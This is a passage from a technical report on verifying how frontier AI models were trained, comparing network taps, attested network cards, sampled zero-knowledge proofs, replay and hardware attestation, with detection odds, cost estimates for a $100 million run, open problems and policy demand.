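The witness can be a passive *network tap*, which the auditor owns and installs on the links between servers. It copies the traffic, removes details that vary between transmissions, and hashes the rest. The alternative is a *SmartNIC*, a network card with its own processors. The card runs firmware signed by its manufacturer and sends its hashes with an attestation.

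| | Auditor's tap | Attested network card |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | Nobody has tampered with the tap or routed traffic around it | The manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the card's resistance to tampering |
| Hashing speed | Over 100 gigabytes per second, as a design target | About 10 gigabytes per second on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 |
| Main obstacle | Nobody has built an open, formally verified tap that works at full speed | The developer has the card in its own building |

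A fast link in an H100 cluster carries about 50 gigabytes per second when busy, and a BlueField-3 could hash only a fifth of that traffic. The BlueField-3 lacks the dedicated SHA-256 circuits that NVIDIA included in the previous model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect BlueField-4 to hash about 40 gigabytes per second.

The card also brings back the problem the proofs were supposed to solve, since its manufacturer could certify a false key and its owner could open it up. The researchers see it as a stopgap for early adopters and want taps for any agreement that must withstand a well-resourced cheat.

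The tap mixes a secret key into its hashes so that an auditor who guesses the traffic can't confirm the guess. The auditor therefore must not know the key, despite owning the tap. The security analysis assumes the tap works as designed and does not cover one that somebody has broken into or whose operator colludes with the developer.

In this design, the two kinds of evidence mostly cover different parts of the claim. If the witness fails, the proofs still show that the sampled arithmetic is correct, but not that the declared cluster did it or how many steps it ran. The witness's hashes show that the servers exchanged data, but if the zkVM fails, they can't show that the data came from the declared training. With a tap, the verifier no longer has to trust Intel's or NVIDIA's attestation keys, but it has to trust the tap and accept that samples can miss things.

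### What the samples would catch

To check a matrix product, the zkVM tests 4,605 random entries of the result. The sampling formula for replayed steps also gives the chance of finding a wrong entry.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Wrong entries in a 16,000 × 16,000 matrix | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,560,000 | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 256,000 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 25,600 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 2,560 | 4.5% |

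Raising the bottom figure to 99% would take about 460,000 checks, or 100 times as much work.

All these probabilities assume that the auditor has picked a false step to check. In the paper's own example, the auditor samples 1,000 steps from a run in which 1% are false. The chance of missing every false step is about 1 in 23,000, which is small but far larger than 10⁻²⁰. If only one of the 1.15 million steps in the Llama run were false, a sample of 1,000 would have a 0.09% chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the result "detection-grade" and do not claim cryptographic certainty.

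An auditor who samples both training steps and the data within each batch could miss a swapped document. A 1,000-token document is only 1/16,000 of a 16-million-token batch. The model would process the false document with correct arithmetic, so only a check of the batch against the committed dataset could reveal the swap. If the auditor chose that step and spread 4,605 such checks over the batch, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one landed on the document. However, these checks involve only hashes, so the auditor could run many more of them.

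### Which cost figures are measurements

The paper estimates that training would slow by about 2% to 10%. Most of this comes from deterministic arithmetic, measured on a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimate also includes 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing, which is a target for software that nobody has written yet. The existing hashing routine added 1.6% to 3.3%, which would raise the total to between 3% and 12%. Splitting layers across GPUs, as Meta did, could add another 6% to 10%, although the researchers suggest that much of this delay would overlap with calculation.

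The hashing load looks manageable. The GPUs would have to hash about 35 gigabytes for every 2,048 tokens. For a 16-million-token batch on 16,384 GPUs, that comes to about 17 gigabytes per GPU, or roughly 0.2 seconds of hashing in a six-second step.

The estimate of seven hours to prove a complete step is less convincing because it assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. Each entry in a weight gradient sums contributions from every token in the batch. With 16 million tokens, checking the same number of entries would take roughly 200 times as many equations. The developer could hash partial sums and let the auditor sample those, but that sampling could also miss errors.

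Storage limits what the auditor can ask for. The design keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which fill 81 terabytes but cover only ten minutes of training at six seconds per step. Keeping the weights from all 1.15 million steps would take nearly an exabyte. Without that storage, checking samples from the whole run would require the developer to rebuild old steps exactly from checkpoints, or the auditor to choose samples from each short period before the developer deleted the data. If the developer can't produce a requested value, the auditor rejects the run rather than picking a different sample, because otherwise a cheating developer could hide evidence by claiming to have lost it.

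### Unsolved problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass in the GPU's own number formats, because failure there would mean redesigning the whole protocol.

Matching network messages to the developer's record is also difficult. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, arranges bytes differently depending on its settings. In a ring all-reduce, the messages contain partial sums, but the developer has hashed finished arrays. The researchers suggest modifying the library, adding a layer of auditable software between it and the network card, or persuading NVIDIA to support a mode with a documented format.

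Neither witness can observe the NVLink traffic inside a server. The paper suggests that confidential GPUs might hash this traffic, but current ones cannot do so fast enough. With this approach, the verifier would also have to trust NVIDIA's attestation again for that part of the run.

A cheater could pass off deliberate changes as accidental hardware faults. The researchers estimate that chips would return 100 to 1,000 wrong results without reporting an error during a run of this size, and nobody yet has a reliable test to distinguish such errors from deliberate changes.

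A faster way to check floating-point matrix products could cut the largest part of the proving work by a factor of 10 to 100. The method by Das and colleagues is a possible starting point, but it proves only that a result is close to the exact answer, while this design needs every bit to match.

Finally, the design covers only the pre-training of dense models in one data centre. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which frontier developers increasingly rely on. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the developer would also have to commit to which experts processed each token and prove that the model chose them correctly.

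### Combined proofs on blockchains

Some blockchain networks already combine TEEs and proofs to protect large sums of money. Base, a network created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and regularly reports the results to it. A false result could let a thief withdraw other people's deposits, which total $7.4 billion according to Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1*. Base's system combining TEEs and proofs went live on 28 May, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026).

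According to Base's documentation, a TEE in Amazon's cloud normally reruns a batch of transactions and signs the result. Anyone can then submit a zero-knowledge proof that supports or disputes that result. Users can withdraw their money after as little as a day if both kinds of evidence agree, but they wait longer if there is only one, so that others have time to object. Anyone who disproves a false result receives the TEE operator's deposit.

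Base (2026) says that an attacker would have to compromise several independent systems, but this is true only for fast withdrawals. On the slower route, one forged attestation is enough if nobody disputes it in time. A proof also overrides the TEE when they disagree, so a flaw in the proof system could let a false proof override a correct TEE attestation.

Taiko, another network connected to Ethereum, always requires two proofs. When it added zero-knowledge proofs to its SGX-based system, Taiko (2024) acknowledged that SGX proofs could have bugs. L2BEAT lists four systems that can now supply the two proofs: two SGX programs based on different Ethereum software, and the zkVMs SP1 and RISC Zero. At least one proof must come from a zkVM.

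The prover chooses the pair, so the protection is only as strong as the weakest permitted combination. An attacker could defeat it with a stolen SGX key and a flaw in either zkVM, or with flaws in both zkVMs and no attack on the hardware. Taiko also limits who can submit proofs. L2BEAT counts two approved provers, and Taiko's *Proving system* explains that others can submit proofs only after a delay.

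Systems that look independent can share a weakness. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve behind many zero-knowledge proofs, is no longer safe. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that today's computers can attack it. White, in *Assume it's cooked*, reports that the researchers did not explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. If both of Taiko's zkVMs compress their proofs using this curve, breaking it could let a forger produce both required proofs. Base compresses its SP1 proofs with Groth16, which also relies on an elliptic curve, and a forged proof there would take precedence over the TEE's evidence.

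Any system that combines proofs with hardware evidence also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. ata.network's *Multi-Prover* mentions pausing the process, opening a dispute or asking another independent verifier. A verifier of training runs would need to choose the rule in advance, because the developer may already have spent tens of millions of dollars on the run by the time the evidence conflicts.

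### Accept first, check later

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar combination for AI models that answer queries. A user accepts a response at once if it comes with a valid attestation from an H100. Other people can rerun the query and dispute the answer, and the system requires zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of less than 1% of responses. Much as in the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, a judge settles a dispute by recomputing only the first operation on which the two sides disagree.

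The researchers tested the design only in simulation, and they assume that operators cheat only when they expect to gain from it. With a 1% chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain to deter cheating. The published procedure checks less than 1% of responses, because it selects 1% of batches and proves only one response from each. In batches of 100, each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. The design therefore depends heavily on people rerunning queries without being asked.

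### From transactions to training

A verifier of training could also accept an attestation report at first and demand further checks later. The waiting period could be much longer than a blockchain's, since a model may stay in use for years. Anyone can recompute a result on a blockchain and object to it, but if the training data and weights are private, only an auditor with access to them could do so. The developer would also have to preserve the records until the period ended.

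Blockchain programs use exact integer arithmetic, so a TEE and a zkVM can confirm the same result. In AI training, a confidential GPU would attest to the floating-point run, while most existing proofs would cover an integer version of it, so the two pieces of evidence would be about different models. Requiring both kinds of evidence helps only if the training itself uses integers or the proof reproduces the GPU's rounding.

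Until then, a more practical combination is to attest every step with hardware and recompute a random sample. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of forging the attestation reports, and the verifier recomputes 44 random steps. If the developer falsifies a tenth of the run, the sample will miss the false steps only 1% of the time, so the developer's chance of success falls to about 0.1%. But if the developer needs to falsify just one step out of 1.15 million, the sample will almost certainly miss it, and the chance of success stays close to 10%.

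## What would attesting a frontier training run require?

Outsiders can replay every step of OPEN-1B's training, but it took only about one ten-thousandth of the computation used in the Llama 3.1 run. Frontier runs have since grown, and by early 2025 Baker and colleagues estimated that they used close to hundreds of thousands of AI chips. These runs also have parts that the demonstrations mostly lacked.

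### What the demonstrations leave out

| Part of a frontier run | Hardware attestation | Full proofs | Replay | Sampled proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of servers | Slowdown measured on one server | Prohibitive cost | OPEN-1B used 48 GPUs | Design only |
| Several sites | Not shown | Prohibitive cost | Possible if the order of addition is fixed | Unsolved |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Slowdown measured on one server | Not shown | Possible if the choice of experts is repeatable | Unsolved |
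| Reinforcement learning | Possible, not shown | Not shown | Possible with complete records | Unsolved |
| Restarts and code changes | New reports, and a review of new code | A new statement to prove after each change | Restarts are easy, but new code needs review | A new commitment after each change |
| Hardware faults | Can pass unnoticed | Block the proof of a faulty step | Cause false alarms | Cause false alarms |
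| Chips other than NVIDIA's | Depends on each maker's system | Chip makes little difference | Same chip, or slower portable software | New equations for each chip |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program uses the scores to update the weights. The updated model then writes the next answers, so the run alternates between generating text and training on it. Confidential GPUs lose little throughput when generating long answers. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4% for 256-token answers but by only 1.1% for 2,048-token answers.

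The developer also has to copy the new weights to the GPUs that generate text. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, loading 810 gigabytes onto eight GPUs at 10 gigabytes per second each would take about ten seconds, compared with about two in ordinary mode. This delay is tolerable if each round lasts several minutes.

Replay is harder because the checker has to reproduce the generated text as well as the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer commit to the random seed behind each answer. A grader that is a simple program, such as a test of whether code runs correctly, can be part of the committed recipe, but a grader that is a trained model needs its own evidence of training. If the model searches the web during training, the developer would have to record every response, since the same search may return something different later.

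Reinforcement learning also prevents developers from fixing a random data order in advance, which is a defence against forged records. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data instead.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router decides which experts process each token. The traffic between GPUs therefore depends on the data, which makes it harder for a network witness to match messages to the developer's records. The router also needs a fixed rule for breaking ties between experts. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the step that sends tokens to experts gave repeatable results at every size they tested.

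If all 2,048 servers and 16,384 GPUs had produced new attestation reports when training restarted after each of the 466 stops that Meta reported, the verifier would have had about 8.6 million reports to check. Software could check them, but a person would also have to understand any new training code.

Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that copies finished weights hidden in its data instead of calculating an update. Hardware would correctly attest that this program ran, and a replay would reproduce its result. They suggest requiring developers to split their code into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update rule of perhaps 10,000 characters at most. The verifier could then substitute a backward pass known to be correct and compare the results.

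Hardware faults create a dilemma for anyone who samples, because even an honest run of this size would contain hundreds of silent errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 1.15 million steps in the Llama 3.1 run contained one. The chance that a 44-step check of an honest run would hit at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000/1,150,000)⁴⁴ ≈ 4%

Checking 1% of the steps would turn up about ten mismatches, so the verifier can't reject a run over a single one, even though one false step may be enough to cheat.

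Other chips raise a different problem for each method. Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced forms of confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues, but a verifier would have to trust each company's keys. Sampled proofs currently need separate hand-written equations for NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3, because each chip adds and rounds numbers differently.

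The sampled-proof design relies on an auditor's device on every link between servers. That may be difficult to arrange when training spans several sites, because different companies may own parts of the network between two data centres.

### The bill for a $100 million run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate their costs for a run like Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a training budget of $100 million. Published estimates of what such a run costs range from $60 million to $120 million. The table uses the same budget for the other approaches.

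| Approach | Added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPUs for the whole run | $10–13 million | A 10–13% slowdown measured on one server with eight B200s, projected to the cluster |
| A proof of every step | About $50 trillion | An estimated overhead of 5 × 10⁵ |
| Sampled proofs, in total | $2–10 million | Projected from the four items below |
| Sampled proofs: deterministic arithmetic | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s, then projected |
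| Sampled proofs: hashing | $0.5–1.5 million | Projected for software that nobody has written |
| Sampled proofs: storing recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Projected |
| Sampled proofs: making the proofs | About $326,000 | Projected |
| Replay of 44 steps on the same kind of GPU | $1.6–8.2 million, nearly all for deterministic arithmetic | The same measurement, projected |

The figure for confidential GPUs is probably too low. It leaves out the connections between servers, where confidential mode blocks the fastest route for gradients. Even within one server, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode made steps 27% longer when they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model. A slowdown of that size would add $27 million to the cost of the training run.

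Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the overhead estimate of 5 × 10⁵ to Baker and colleagues. It applies to existing proof systems, which use an integer version of the model. Proving every floating-point operation would take far longer. The sampled-proof design assumes that a GPU can prove a million equations per second, and each multiply-and-add operation needs about 90 equations. At that rate, the GPU could prove about 11,000 operations per second. The same GPU performed about 200 trillion per second in the Llama run, roughly 18 billion times as many, so the design is practical only because it leaves nearly all the arithmetic unproven.

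Two items in the estimate for sampled proofs are uncertain. The first is the slowdown from deterministic arithmetic, which grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.6% at 2,048 tokens, 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. Most of it comes from the backward pass of *attention*, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Meta trained Llama 3.1 mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, which suggests a slowdown near the top of this range. However, a larger model spends a smaller share of its time on attention, which would reduce the slowdown.

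The second is the cost of the proofs. The $326,000 includes proofs of ten complete training steps at about $14,000 each. Batches of 16 million tokens need roughly 200 times as many equations, so those ten proofs could cost $28 million.

A regulator interested only in the amount of computation would need much less proof, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Opening the commitment at one position would expose layers wider than declared, because their weights would not fit the declared dimensions. Extra layers would show up as extra traffic between servers. The developer would still have to pay for deterministic training and hashing.

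Replaying 44 steps would cost only about $4,000 in GPU time if the checker had the same chips. Allowing replay on almost any machine, as OPEN-1B does, would add more than $400 million to the training budget if it caused the same 5.2-fold slowdown.

### Assessments from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Shavit judged that cryptographic proofs could not efficiently cover long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. He proposed monitoring the chips and replaying parts of the training instead.

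Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of proofs two years later, after interviewing 18 experts. They recommend building up to six layers of verification:

- security features in the AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters, combined with replay
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer should be able to expose a violation by itself. The layers that depend on people could start soonest, and a frontier run involves many potential witnesses. Meta, for example, listed 529 contributors to Llama 3. A developer could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

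They are most pessimistic about relying on the AI chips. They expect that, without a major effort, those chips will have security flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, a family of proposals by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others, would move the security into separate devices around the chips. A tamper-resistant enclosure would hold the server, and a device inside would monitor the server's traffic. Some versions would also stop the server from running work that breaks the agreed rules. This could deal with hidden data centres, because a locked server would be of little use there. But whoever controlled the lock could disable a rival's computers, so the proposals include a requirement that several parties approve any such shutdown.

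Network taps are difficult to engineer. Baker and colleagues note that links between individual chips carry about a terabyte per second and often use proprietary technology. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but at 100 gigabytes per second a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to analyse the data immediately or keep only a sample.

Taps also conflict with confidential GPUs, because a tap can't read encrypted traffic without the key. A developer who wanted both would have to share keys with a protected checking device or use confidential mode only for occasional tests.

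Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe that sampling overcomes the objection to proofs. Shavit and Baker's team both doubted that proving a whole run would be practical, but the new design involves proving only a sample of the run, so the conclusions are compatible.

Gloria Z is more hopeful about trusted hardware. She expects years of testing to fix many of its weaknesses, as long as chip designs become more open. Her main reservations are still about who certifies the keys and how to account for hidden computation.

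### Three years or ten

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for sampled proofs in about 36 months, around mid-2029. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. A chip must be specified, designed, formally verified, manufactured and certified, and then developers have to install it throughout their clusters. An open design that several countries share could take longer, because the countries would have to agree on it.

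Both forecasts come from people who favour sampled proofs. The shorter one ends with a proof of concept for dense models at one site, while the longer one ends with chips in use across whole clusters. The shorter forecast also depends on solving the open problems of matching network messages to the developer's records and proving the backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic. It requires faster deterministic attention too, because the backward pass of deterministic attention currently runs 23% to 82% slower than the ordinary version and the target is under 5%.

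AI tools could speed up development of the software more than manufacturing of the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that such tools may reduce the cost of formal verification, but a factory still needs time to make and test chips.

Commercial incentives favour the confidential GPUs already on sale. Gloria Z points out that companies want to offer private AI services, so they have their own reasons to improve attestation. They gain much less from making it secure against a government that can open the servers or pressure the chipmaker. Security can also reduce speed, and one hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to accept that.

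Export rules could give chipmakers a stronger motive. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to many countries. Baker's team suggests that if buyers could prove how they used the chips, governments might replace some blanket bans with narrower rules, and chipmakers could sell more.

### Who is asking for it

Regulation has created a use for attested training but has not required it. The EU's AI Act relies on developers to report their own computation. So did a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, that set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

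The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but for safety evaluations rather than training. Mithril Security has been developing AICert, an open-source tool for tracing how a model was trained. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AICert among the available products but warns that it was still under development in August 2025 and unsuitable for production.

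Research funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly in 2025. Even $10 million is only about a seventh of the budget for the example run.

Demand for verification could rise suddenly after an accident or attack, as it did for other international security cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis and 9/11. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the technology has to exist before negotiations begin. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a system for verifying compliance.

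### What laboratories and vendors would have to change

A laboratory would have to prepare for verification before the run by committing to its data and procedure, and then record every later change. Replay and sampled proofs would also require it to save the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the dataset, the random seeds and the GPU routines in use.

For sampled proofs, the laboratory would also need to translate its training code into a standard description that the proof system can read. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose an automatic converter, but it would have to cover every operation that frontier developers use. A mistake in the converter would make an honest developer's proof fail.

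Chipmakers would have to disclose more, because replaying a run accurately on other hardware requires knowing their rounding rules, and a network witness needs a documented message format. Baker and colleagues also want independent experts to attack the security features before those features go into large numbers of chips. Several of their interviewees recommended a separate security module on the chip, which is simpler to protect than NVIDIA's more general-purpose processor.

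The industry also needs common standards. Nertney and Gilson, the NVIDIA engineers working on attestation for whole racks, say the open problems include inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes, then having world-class teams try to break the results, and only then manufacturing the hardware at scale. A pilot on a real training run could replace many of the projected costs with measurements while the design is still cheap to change.
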